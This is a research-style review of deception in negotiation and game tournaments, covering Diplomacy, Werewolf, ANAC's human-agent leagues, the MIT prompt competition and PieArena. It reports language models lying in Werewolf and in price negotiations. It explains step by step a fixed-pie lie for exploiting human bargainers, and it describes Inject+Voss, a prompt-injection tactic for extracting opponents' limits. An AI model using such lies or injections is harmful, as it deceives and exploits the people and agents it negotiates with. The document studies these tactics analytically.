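Wongkamjan and colleagues measured deception by training a program to extract promised moves from messages and comparing them with the orders players gave. They measured persuasion by recording each player's intended moves before discussion began and checking whether the player switched to a move someone had suggested.

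| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did and was about half as good as they were at persuading people. The commitment figures are rough because about half of the cases flagged by the program used to detect broken commitments were false alarms, and that program could not detect a false pledge of alliance that named no move. The persuasion measure was more accurate.

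People nevertheless thought that Cicero lied more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, spotting five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. Players knew from the start that some opponents were programs, and they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, is quoted in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* as saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Cicero's success is therefore poor evidence that deception wins at Diplomacy.

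### A game in which one team must lie

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who know one another, and the rest are villagers who don't know anyone else's role. Each day the players talk and vote to eliminate somebody, and each night the werewolves kill a villager. One villager, the seer, can secretly learn a player's role each night. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf, so the werewolves have to hide their roles to win.

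ANAC's 2019 Werewolf league used a restricted language with fixed keywords. An agent could declare a role, announce a vote, request an action or combine such statements with AND, NOT and BECAUSE. For example, it could say it was voting for agent 3 because agent 3 had failed to vote against a werewolf. A werewolf could lie by declaring a false role or reporting an inspection that never took place. Every statement had an exact meaning, so an agent could compare it directly with votes and other claims.

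Of the 74 agents submitted to the Werewolf competition, 43 had disqualifying bugs. The winner, Takeda, won 60% of its games overall and 68% as a villager. The best agents gained more from classifying other players than from arguing with them. Takeda and four other finalists used machine learning to estimate each player's team, while the remaining finalists followed handwritten rules, including some for when to reveal a role. The finalists barely used the new logical and causal statements and hardly responded to one another, which Aydoğan and colleagues call a "wait and detect" strategy.

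### Language models as werewolves

The Werewolf contest has continued outside ANAC, with a division in which agents write ordinary sentences. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) describes eight entrants, seven of them based on language models. Several used planned lies. GPTaku's designers had it claim to be the seer even when it was an ordinary villager, a trick they took from expert human players. When kanolab-nw was trying to get a player eliminated, it ended the day with a remark meant to make others suspect that player, such as asking why the player doubted nobody.

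In five-player games, CanisLupus won about 67% of the time and kanolab-nw 63%. The eighth entrant, mille, was a rule-based program from 2017 that translated the old keywords into English. It won 44% of the time, a higher rate than that of one language-model agent. Each agent played only about 75 games, so small differences mean little. With 13 players, agents ignored questions, missed important role claims and often just agreed with whoever had spoken before. The werewolves could talk privately but showed little teamwork.

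Other contests keep a model's private reasoning separate from its public messages, as *Game Arena* (2026) describes for a competition on Google's Kaggle platform. This gives researchers some evidence of whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. In one game in Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the model Kimi-K2, playing a werewolf, carelessly named the player the werewolves had attacked. It then claimed to be the witch, a villager who would also have known who was attacked. In its private notes, it reasoned that the real witch might stay silent to avoid becoming a target. The lie kept it in the game until the real witch poisoned it. In another game, the real seer exposed Grok 4 as a werewolf, but Grok 4 claimed to be the seer, and the last undecided villager believed it.

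Villagers are less skilled at detecting such lies. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 eight-player games between language models. The werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and the rest had no winner. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. Their judgements were right 52% of the time. They were less suspicious of the werewolves than of the doctor and the seer, who were on the villagers' side but often withheld information.

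When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time. But speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so a player that distrusted everything would have been right almost as often. Speakers also applied this label to omissions, which are often only concealment. The paper reports inconsistent deception rates for werewolves, with 31% in the abstract but 76% (56 of 74 statements) in the detailed results.

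Newer models may be better at detecting deception. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Kaggle competition's Werewolf ranking in January 2026 and could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims.

### What carries over to trade

| | Supply chain | Diplomacy | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Many factories, bargaining in private pairs | Seven players | Usually 5 to 15 players in two teams |
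| Enforcement | The simulator carries out contracts and charges for shortfalls | None in the board game; D-Brane probably kept deals in the league | None |
| What others can check | Delivery, but not an agent's costs or needs | Every move, once the turn is over | Votes, but usually not roles |
| Can both sides gain? | Yes | Yes, until an alliance ends | No |

The supply chain league is the closest to real trade, but its goods are all identical. An agent can't sell a faulty part as a sound one, and a partner never has to prove a breach. The league is good evidence about bargaining where enforcement is easy and certain, but it has little bearing on markets where quality is hard to check or a cheated buyer can't recover its money.

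Diplomacy resembles repeated trade without courts, since players see at once who broke a promise and can refuse to help that player again. But only one player can win outright, which gives every ally a reason to betray the others eventually. Two firms that profit from dealing with each other don't have that reason, so the betrayal rate in Diplomacy would probably overstate the risk in a lasting business relationship.

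Werewolf measures how well an agent lies when its role requires it, so its results are weak evidence of how often the agent would lie when honesty would also work. The villagers are also unusually vulnerable to deception because they have to act on doubtful claims, whereas a suspicious buyer can walk away. The lies themselves are more relevant to negotiation. Kimi-K2's claim to be the witch worked for a while because the only player who could refute it had a reason to keep quiet. A seller who invents a higher offer from another buyer is even safer, because nobody in the negotiation can refute it.

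## Tournaments in which agents negotiate with people

A negotiator's priorities are about as hard to check as an outside offer. In 2017, ANAC held its first Human-Agent League, in which agents bargained with members of the public. LyingAgent, which told the fixed-pie lie about its priorities, scored the most points. Its win is the clearest case of a lie succeeding in an ANAC tournament. The agent's author had helped develop the theory of that lie a year earlier.

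### Copying the other side's priorities

In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson asked how a selfish negotiator could gain the most by lying to a typical person while still seeming fair. They based their model of a typical person on research on human bargaining. People tend to want an even split and to prefer deals that waste nothing. They answer questions about their priorities honestly if the other side reveals something in return. They also tend to assume that the other side wants the same things they do, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias because it makes people see only a fixed amount of value to divide.

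The liar has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Each side ranks N issues, such as kinds of fruit, and gives N points to the one it wants most, down to 1 for the one it wants least. Let aᵢ be the liar's true points for issue i, fᵢ the points it pretends to have, and bᵢ the other side's points. The liar takes an amount xᵢ of the issue and the other side takes yᵢ. For any false ranking, the deal that looks fair and efficient is the one that maximises

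Σ fᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ.

The condition stops the liar from appearing to get more than the other side. The liar then chooses the false ranking that leads to the deal with the largest true total for itself, Σ aᵢxᵢ.

Gratch and his co-authors credit a colleague, Nguyen, with proving that the liar should copy the other side's ranking if every issue has the same number of levels (as many apples as oranges, for example). Copying makes both sides seem to have the same priorities, so no swap looks good for both and any complete division looks efficient. The liar can then pick its favourite among the divisions that look even.

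Suppose two sides negotiate over five issues, can split each one however they like, and rank them in exactly opposite orders. If both are honest, each gets its two favourites and half of the middle issue, for 10.5 points out of a possible 15. If one side lies and claims to share the other's ranking, it can offer all of the issue the other side wants most and five eighths of the next. The other side gets 7.5 points and the liar appears to get 7.5 too, but by its true ranking the liar gets 12.75.

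Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 possible pairs of rankings of five issues. Lying never lowered the liar's total. When the issues were divisible, lying always raised it unless the two sides really had the same ranking.

The lie works the same way in the three-item negotiation, although the values there are not ranks. A values X, Y and Z at 5, 3 and 2, but claims to share B's values of 2, 3 and 5. A then proposes to keep X and Y and leave Z for B. This split appears to give each side 5, but A actually gets 8. If A had been honest, B would have seen that the split was 8 to 5 and could reasonably have asked for Y.

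The proof applies only when the liar already knows the other side's ranking, the issues all have the same number of levels, and their values add up. It covers lies about the order of the liar's priorities, but not about how strongly the liar holds them or what the liar would get without a deal.

An agent that wants to lie about its preferences but doesn't know the person's has to ask, and people expect it to share its own in return. The simplest method is to always claim the same preferences as the person. If the person prefers apples to oranges, the agent says it does too. Lying before asking is risky, because a negotiator that pretends to love apples and then learns that the other side likes them least must either accept apples it doesn't want or admit the lie.

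Gratch and colleagues simulated this situation with an honest opponent whose ranking of five issues was the reverse of the agent's. The agent asked between one and ten questions, then made a single final offer. The fixed-pie lie earned the most once the agent had learned the whole ranking, but an honest agent did better at some lower question counts.

### The same offer from a liar and an honest opponent

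The researchers also tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each person read a conversation with an imaginary opponent about dividing a basket of fruit, then decided whether to accept the opponent's offer. Everyone saw the same offer, but the opponent's statements about its own priorities differed.

| What the opponent said about its priorities | People who accepted | Average fairness rating (out of 5) |
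|---|---|---|
| A lie: they were the same as the person's | 88% | 3.73 |
| The truth | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

People who read the lie thought they were getting half of what was available. Those who read the truth could see that the two sides wanted different fruit and that the opponent was keeping most of the benefit. People trusted the lying opponent about as much as the honest one.

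The comparison puts the honest opponent at a disadvantage, because it made a lopsided offer that only a lie could make look even. An honest negotiator could have added some fruit to the offer, which would probably have raised its chances of a deal. The experiment therefore shows that the lie makes a lopsided offer more acceptable, but not how much more a liar would earn than an honest negotiator who chose a suitable offer. The participants also only imagined the negotiation and couldn't make a counteroffer.

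B might have exposed the lie by proposing the reverse of the deal on the table, as Gratch and colleagues suggest. In the three-item case, B would offer Z to A and take X and Y. B gets 5 either way, and so does A by the values it has claimed, so A should have no objection. But Z is really worth only 2 to A, which is less than its reservation value of 4. A must either refuse a deal that its claimed values make as good as the original, or accept one that is worse for it than no deal.

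This test takes little effort, but B has to be suspicious enough to use it, and the lie is meant to leave B satisfied. A company that told different lies to different customers would also risk exposure, because the customers could compare what they were told.

### LyingAgent in 2017

The Human-Agent League ran on IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a web platform from the University of Southern California. A person using IAGO can make offers, state preferences, show emotions and choose from a list of prepared sentences, but an agent can send any text its designer likes.

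Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018), in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League*, report that the organisers matched each agent with 25 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person negotiated with one agent for ten minutes. People earned lottery tickets for $10 credits based on their points, so they had some reason to bargain well.

The two sides divided four kinds of item, with 3, 2, 6 and 3 units available. Both stood to gain most from the six-unit item, but they had different preferences for the two three-unit items, which gave a liar something to misrepresent. Because the numbers of units differed, Nguyen's proof did not guarantee that claiming to share the person's ranking was the best lie.

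LyingAgent copied it anyway, and it was friendly throughout. It averaged 9.64 points more than Pinocchio, the honest sample agent that every entrant received.

The runner-up, Agent Cena from Southwest University in China, averaged 6.86 points more than Pinocchio by applying pressure. It opened by demanding 90% of the total value, conceded slowly until the last three minutes, and sent angry and aggressive messages. The organisers gave LyingAgent first prize because its average was higher than Cena's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The league's results are therefore good evidence that LyingAgent outscored a friendly agent that made fair offers, but not that lying works better than pressure.

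The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the lie, since LyingAgent differed from Pinocchio in other ways, including how it made offers. An honest copy of LyingAgent would have been the ideal comparison, but nobody entered one. Still, one pattern suggests that the lie mattered. LyingAgent scored worse the more offers it made, but the drop was much smaller when the person had told it a lot about their preferences, which an agent needs to know to tell a convincing fixed-pie lie.

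LyingAgent's deals were close to a 70/30 split in its favour, and Mell and colleagues concluded that it had convinced people they were getting a fair deal. This is an inference, because the questions behind the competition's likeability score asked how satisfied people were with the agreement, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again, not whether the deal was fair. People tended to rate every other agent lower when it took a larger share, but they tended to rate LyingAgent slightly higher, although this trend was too weak to be significant. Opinions of LyingAgent varied widely, so the lie probably didn't convince everyone.

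Zahra Nazari, who wrote LyingAgent, also co-wrote *The Misrepresentation Game* with two others and worked at the University of Southern California, where Mell and Gratch had developed IAGO. Gratch also helped to write up the league's results. Nothing suggests that the organisers favoured Nazari, and they kept the details of the task secret until designers had submitted their agents. But LyingAgent came from the group that knew both the platform and the lie best, so its win is weaker evidence than an outside team's win would have been.

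### Three negotiations in a row

The organisers doubted that lying would work over repeated negotiations. After the 2017 league, they wrote that the scores of agents such as Cena and LyingAgent might fall sharply if people had to deal with them again. In 2018, they therefore had each person negotiate with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each time. They dropped the prize for likeability because they expected an unpopular agent to lose points in the later rounds anyway.

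Equalist, from Bar-Ilan University, won with an average of 89.72 points over the three negotiations, compared with 72.82 for Pinocchio. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019), in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, explain that Equalist offered the person a very good deal in the first negotiation in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second, then bargained hard in the third.

| | First negotiation | Second negotiation | Third negotiation |
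|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 |
| Average of all agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 |

Equalist gave up very little for its favour. In the first negotiation it earned almost as much as the average agent, which had made no promises, and in the second it earned over nine points more than average. Mell and colleagues suggest that people remember that they owe a favour but have trouble keeping track of how large it was.

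Taking advantage of people's tendency to return favours is not deception unless the agent makes a false claim about the favour, and the organisers mention no such claim in their account of Equalist. Equalist also took the greater risk because it gave its favour first, and a person who cared only about points could have accepted it without returning it.

Ten agents entered in 2018. The organisers describe the strategies of eight and don't mention lying about preferences in any of them. The other two agents, Cyh and Smoc, might have lied, but neither won. LyingAgent did not take part, and XDS, the agent closest to Equalist in points, tried to allow for people's lies. The league therefore showed that an agent could do very well over several rounds without lying, but it didn't test whether lying stops working when negotiations are repeated.

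The organisers' expectation is more convincing for Cena than for LyingAgent. People notice aggression at once and can punish it in the next round, but they can punish a lie only if they discover it. Someone who leaves the first negotiation believing the split was fair has no reason to be tougher in the second. Repetition might still help, to a degree that depends on how often people notice the lies, because more rounds would give them more chances to catch a liar and a liar caught early would lose more.

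The 2018 results also suggest how a fixed-pie lie might avoid causing resentment. In negotiations where the two sides together earned many points, people liked an agent less the further it pulled ahead of them. In negotiations with a low joint total, this pattern disappeared. Mell and colleagues offer one possible explanation: people who haven't found a deal that is good for both sides don't realise how badly they are doing. A fixed-pie lie keeps people in that position by hiding the extra value the two sides could have shared. But these are correlations across 240 people and eleven very different agents, so other explanations are possible.

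### Telling an agent to lie

Nazari chose to have LyingAgent lie, but people who use an agent to buy a car or sell a house might have to decide for themselves whether it lies. Earlier research by de Melo and colleagues had suggested that they would choose well, since people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, found the opposite. They asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a home, and to rate 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise) to 7 (would certainly authorise). Some rated the tactics for an agent negotiating on their behalf, and the others for their own use. On a combined scale that the researchers call deception, the average was 4.17 for an agent and 3.86 for oneself.

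Most of the difference came from inexperienced negotiators. Experienced ones accepted these tactics about as readily when they would be bargaining in person.

The scale covers more than deception in the strict sense, since it combines misrepresentation with withholding information and strategic displays of anger or disappointment. People were much more willing to authorise withholding information (5.09 on average) than misrepresentation (3.69), so many of them accepted concealment but not lying. The effect of using an agent was small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers repeated the study with 173 people, although the averages differed in the same direction.

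In a third study, 190 people first chose tactics for their own agent, then negotiated for ten minutes on IAGO with an agent that supposedly represented somebody else, and then chose again. The agent they met was either fair or tough, and either polite or rude. The tough ones opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded gradually. None of them lied, and all answered questions about their preferences truthfully.

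*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), an earlier report on the same experiment, has the clearest results on lying itself, with separate figures for misrepresentation. Average willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 among people who had met a tough agent, and went from 3.96 to 3.84 among those who had met a fair one. The two groups differed somewhat before they had met any agent, so chance may account for part of the contrast. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

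Holding out, which is not deceptive, was the most successful approach in many of ANAC's offer-only tournaments. But this experiment suggests that a person who has just faced a tough agent may be more willing to let their own agent lie to the next one. The evidence covers only what people said they would authorise, and they might instruct an agent differently with their own money at stake.

Some professional rules also tolerate such lies. Gratch and colleagues point out that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but does not treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. A lawyer who told a fixed-pie lie could argue that it was a statement about value.

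### Free text in 2026

ANAC ran the league on IAGO until 2022, then brought the league back on a new platform. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) describes a trial at a conference in Montreal in which the contestants were people and the best negotiators won prizes. Twenty-seven people held 1,452 negotiations with agents, exchanging only offers. They reached agreement in 49% of negotiations in one type of scenario, 47% in another and 40% in the third.

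These low rates are a poor measure of how well people and agents can bargain, because the scoring encouraged people to gamble. Anyone who negotiated more than four times in one type of scenario kept only their three best scores. A failed negotiation then wasted a few minutes but didn't lower their score, so it made sense to hold out for an excellent deal and try again if they didn't get one. The two winners negotiated 177 and 203 times.

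The first full league on the new platform followed in 2026. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), agents and people took turns making offers and could attach free text to them. Entrants could write their own strategy or adapt the prompts of a language model. The rules set out an optional qualifying round against language models that imitated people with various personalities, followed by rounds against people recruited online. The organisers assessed agents on the utility they achieved and how their human partners perceived them.

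ANAC announced the winners in both categories on 20 August 2026 and lists them in its archive. The last public leaderboard has Closerv22 first with 5,948 points and NegotiatorX second with 5,844. ANAC's *Tournament 19180* lists that run under the online stage, so it is not the final result, and NegotiatorX did not run in the official competition because its name broke the rules. Each agent's score came from only 24 negotiations. Closerv22's results had a standard deviation of 4,172 points, so its average is uncertain by about 850 points in either direction, far more than its 104-point lead.

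The call for submissions allows agents to use text to "influence or inform" people and contains no rule against false statements. Neither of the league's measures can show whether lying helped. An undetected lie can increase an agent's utility without harming its partner's opinion of it, as LyingAgent's results suggest. The main league that year scored how accurately agents understood each other's preferences, but this league did not score what people believed. A researcher would have to compare each agent's messages with its true utility function to find the lies.

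If the language models that imitated people in the qualifying round were more suspicious than real people, the round would have eliminated agents whose lies would have worked later, and if they were more trusting, it would have favoured agents whose lies real people would have seen through.

### Which results depend on human habits

Several of these tactics succeed because of how people bargain, and a program on the other side might respond very differently.

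| Tactic | What it relies on in a person | What a program could do |
|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent's fixed-pie lie | Believing what others say about their priorities, and accepting a split that looks even | Ignore the statements, or check them against offers |
| Equalist's favours | Feeling obliged to return a favour without measuring it exactly | Keep exact accounts, or take the favour and return nothing |
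| Cena's aggression | Giving way under pressure and anger | Ignore the tone and evaluate only the offers |

Many of the programs in ANAC's offer-only leagues ignored fairness, so a fixed-pie lie would gain nothing against them. A program that weighs fairness and accepts every declaration as true may still be hard to exploit. Suppose A and B declare their values for the three items and then, like Rosenschein and Zlotkin's postmen, choose the deal with the highest product of declared utilities, tossing a coin to break ties. If both are honest, two deals tie, one worth 8 to A and the other worth 5, so A expects 6.5.

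If A copies B's values, two deals again tie, but now A gets either X and Y, worth 8, or only Z, worth 2. A gets 5 on average, or 6 if it can reject the bad deal and keep its reservation value of 4. Either way, lying is worse for A than honesty. Against a person, the same lie earns A 8, because A proposes the deal it prefers and the person, seeing an even split, has no reason to ask for the other.

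Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of the habits that LyingAgent and Equalist exploited, but the leagues against people can't show whether the models did. The findings on what people will authorise are more likely to apply to trade between software agents, because people would still choose the instructions on both sides.

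## Tournaments between language-model negotiators

Since 2025, researchers have also held contests in which language models bargain with one another, usually in ordinary sentences. The largest was the MIT AI Negotiation Competition, held in February 2025 according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. People from more than 40 countries took part, and their agents held 180,098 negotiations. Friendly agents did well, but the detailed results don't show that honesty was rewarded.

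### Prompts instead of programs

Each entrant to the MIT competition wrote a prompt rather than code. The prompt was a set of plain-language instructions that had to work for any role in any scenario. The organisers added the agent's role and the facts of the scenario, then gave the combined text to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They also told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice. Every agent ran on the same model, so the agents differed only in their prompts.

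Entrants had limited control over their negotiators. Pungas recalls in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that they had only a text box to work with, and that the instructions the organisers placed around his text often overrode it.

In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants saw their results and could revise their prompts. The 197 agents that went on to the final round faced three new scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, for 392 negotiations per agent.

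In the chair scenario, the agents negotiated only over price. The seller could sell the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could buy a similar chair for $120, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. The two contracts covered several issues, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other, so agents could gain by trading concessions, as in the three-item negotiation.

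The agents failed to agree in 32% of the chair negotiations, 31% of the employment negotiations and 37% of the rental negotiations. A sale of the chair was worth $80 to the two sides together, so agents that always agreed would have gained $40 each on average. The agents actually gained $27.64 on average, and failed negotiations account for the whole shortfall.

GPT-4o-mini also made basic mistakes. In one published negotiation, the seller asked for $100 and the buyer then suggested a price closer to the store's price of $120.

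The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value the two sides created together, the impression they made on the other side, and how few messages they needed. To measure the impression, they had the agents fill in a questionnaire designed for human negotiators, with questions about fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process. They had tested this method on 228 cases in which a person had already filled in the questionnaire, and the model's answers correlated moderately with the person's, at 0.58.

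### What warmth and dominance changed

To compare styles, the researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth covered friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs. Dominance covered assertiveness, ambitious opening demands and the use of outside alternatives as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

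They then estimated how an agent's results varied with its warmth and dominance scores. The table shows the expected difference in results, based on these estimates, between two agents that are equally dominant but 50 points apart in warmth.

| Scenario | Warmer agent's gain over all negotiations | Warmer agent's gain when a deal was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Table | $6 more | $6 less |
| Chair | $3 more | $1 less (could be chance) |
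| Employment contract | 112 points more | 33 points less |
| Rental contract | 226 points more | 90 points less |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although their terms in those deals were no better than a colder agent's and usually slightly worse. In the two contract scenarios, the joint-value figures imply that the deal rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with an extra 50 points of warmth.

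The other side's satisfaction followed the same pattern. An extra 50 points of warmth raised it by 0.25 to 0.5 points across all negotiations, but by at most 0.02 points among those that ended in a deal. Agents that had reached a deal gave nearly identical ratings, whoever they had negotiated with. The satisfaction score therefore mostly reflected whether the two sides had agreed.

Dominance mattered less. In the chair scenario, 50 extra points of dominance were worth about $3 across all negotiations and $4 when the agents reached a deal. In the other three scenarios, dominance made no reliable difference to an agent's overall earnings. In the estimates, impasses were linked to a lack of warmth, and dominance on its own had no reliable effect on the deal rate in any scenario, although Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse.

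All of these effects are small compared with how much an agent's earnings varied from one negotiation to the next. Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of that variation.

### Tone, soft bargaining or honesty

Warm prompts may have produced more deals in at least two ways. The other side may have stayed longer because of the friendly tone, or the warm agent may have conceded more. Warm agents also accepted worse terms, which fits both explanations. An agent that concedes more gets worse terms, and an agent that keeps difficult negotiations going will close some poor deals that a colder agent would have lost.

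The researchers also analysed the messages and found that gratitude, questions and positive language were associated with more agreements. The wording may not have caused the agreements, since a negotiator has more reason to say thank you when the talks are going well. A better test would keep an agent's offers fixed and change only the words around them.

Honesty is a weaker candidate than either, because the researchers did not measure it and a prompt could score high on warmth without any commitment to telling the truth. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth, but its designer had told it to act as though it weren't thinking of its own gain. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its designer told it to build rapport, open with an extreme demand, never reveal its own limit and use whatever the other side let slip. Most of this is concealment and tough bargaining,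 done politely. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent did well at reaching deals, at claiming and creating value, and at leaving the other side satisfied.

The competition's best-known failure was an agent called The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its designer told it to lie about deadlines, invent facts and attack its opponents personally. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

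However, its failure is weak evidence about lying. In the one negotiation that the researchers published, The Art of the Deal was selling the chair and twice told the buyer, truthfully, that the store would pay only $40 for it. It then refused to go below $140, although the buyer had already said that similar chairs cost $120. No buyer with that alternative should have accepted, however politely the seller asked. A competent liar would have hidden the store's $40 offer and settled for slightly less than $120.

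Michelle Vaccaro, who led the research, compares the result with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did well at the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison is loose. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to betray its partner, but warmth in the MIT competition was a style of writing, so an agent could be warm and exploit its partner in the same message. Axelrod's programs also played the same partner many times, while the MIT agents had no memory of earlier meetings.

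Jared Curhan, another of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side has to keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In the chair scenario, both sides had a store to fall back on.

Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from their first-round results. On average, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant for the final.

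### How the winner prepared

The overall winner, NegoMate, came first for points in the contract scenarios, second for the other side's satisfaction and third for value created. Its designer used chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. NegoMate analysed the negotiation in several steps before making an offer:

1. It identified its role and ranked its objectives.
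2. It worked out how much each issue mattered to those objectives.
3. It set an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away.
4. It considered what the other side probably wanted and what that side might know that it didn't.
5. It compared several strategies, then chose an opening position, a plan for concessions and a minimum.

Textbooks have long recommended this kind of preparation, and NegoMate could do all of it in every negotiation, which people rarely do. Its designer also had it ask the other side to name a price first. He or she hid NegoMate's written analysis from opponents, which was essential because the analysis contained its minimum.

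None of these instructions called for a false statement. NegoMate concealed its limits and planned its concessions, much like ANAC's winners, but it also created a lot of value for the other side. It is the best evidence from the competition that an agent could win without deception, though only its transcripts could show whether the model ever said anything false.

### Injected instructions

Free text also let entrants use prompt injection, which was impossible in ANAC's offer-only leagues. In prompt injection, an agent puts an instruction into a message in the hope that the other model will obey it. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and it sometimes confuses the two. Entrants used the tactic to try to get opponents to disclose information they should have kept private.

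The best-documented case is Inject+Voss, by Taivo Pungas of Pactum, a company that sells automated negotiation. If an opponent disclosed the worst deal it would accept, Inject+Voss insisted on those terms. Otherwise, it answered each offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", a stock question from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, and waited for a better offer. Pungas observed that models tended to stand by the limits they had disclosed, which made the disclosures more valuable.

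The organisers ranked the agent with the others and presented it as evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models. Pungas says it won the category for most value claimed, but the organisers' published analysis puts it second on that measure. The overall ranking combined value claimed with the other side's satisfaction, and the agent placed lower overall because it was in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *ai meets negotiation* includes gullibility among the lessons from the competition, because some bots revealed their final offers early.

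Some of Inject+Voss's opponents may have reported low satisfaction because they ended up without a deal. Satisfaction depended mostly on whether there was a deal, and when an injection failed, Inject+Voss would accept an offer only after the opponent had repeated it five times in a row. This explanation is simpler than the organisers' suggestion that the low scores reflect the damage exploitation does to a relationship.

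Unlike the lies in ANAC's leagues, such as the fixed-pie lie, an injection takes the decision away from the opponent. The message in this case did include a false statement, but it was about the exchange itself rather than the agent's preferences, limits or goods.

Inject+Voss's success reflects its opponents' credulity at least as much as its own skill, as with any cheap talk that works. But they didn't believe everything. While testing other agents, Pungas also tried and failed to convince them that they had already offered him a good price.

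### Language models against business students

The MIT results come from one small model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, on cases from a business-school negotiation course. The researchers began with 326 models and kept 13, rejecting, for example, models that agreed to a deal when no possible deal was good for both sides. Two negotiators exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds. The researchers collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions involving students at an elite American business school.

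In one case, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the joint gain in 68 successful negotiations. Students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage could be due to the role. The other case was a job offer with seven issues, and students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation. They got 53.8% of the joint gain in 40 successful negotiations, but their lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

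Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 0.87 on a scale of joint gain, which measures how much value two negotiators create together. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.96, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.80.

Some agents used a program that made the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.90 and made no detectable difference to GPT-5. These steps resemble NegoMate's preparation, so NegoMate may have had an advantage in 2025 partly because the model didn't prepare unless told to. Entrants with a stronger model might gain much less from the same prompt.

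Stronger models also reached deals more often. In *PieArena*, models playing one another reached deals in 79% to 96.5% of games, compared with averages of 63% to 75% in the MIT scenarios, though the comparison is rough because the cases were different. If warm agents gained by avoiding failed negotiations, warmth should help less among models that rarely fail to agree.

### Lies that the deal scores hide

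Unlike the MIT researchers, Zhu and colleagues measured deception directly by having the transcripts judged for lies. Rates differed greatly between models:

| Model | Lie rate over all cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% |

Models often lied more when they negotiated only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23.3% in cases with several issues to 50.4% in the price-only case, and the rate for o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can talk only about price has to rely on claims about costs, urgency and other offers, which nobody can check.

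Agents that lied more often than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain. Zhu and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates went with an extra 3.23 percentage points. If a unit is the full range from never lying to always lying, as the percentages suggest, an agent that lied 20 percentage points more often than its opponent would get only about 0.6 points more. The lies may not have caused even that difference, since models that lie more often may also bargain harder. Grok 4 achieved competitive results with the lowest lie rate in the table.

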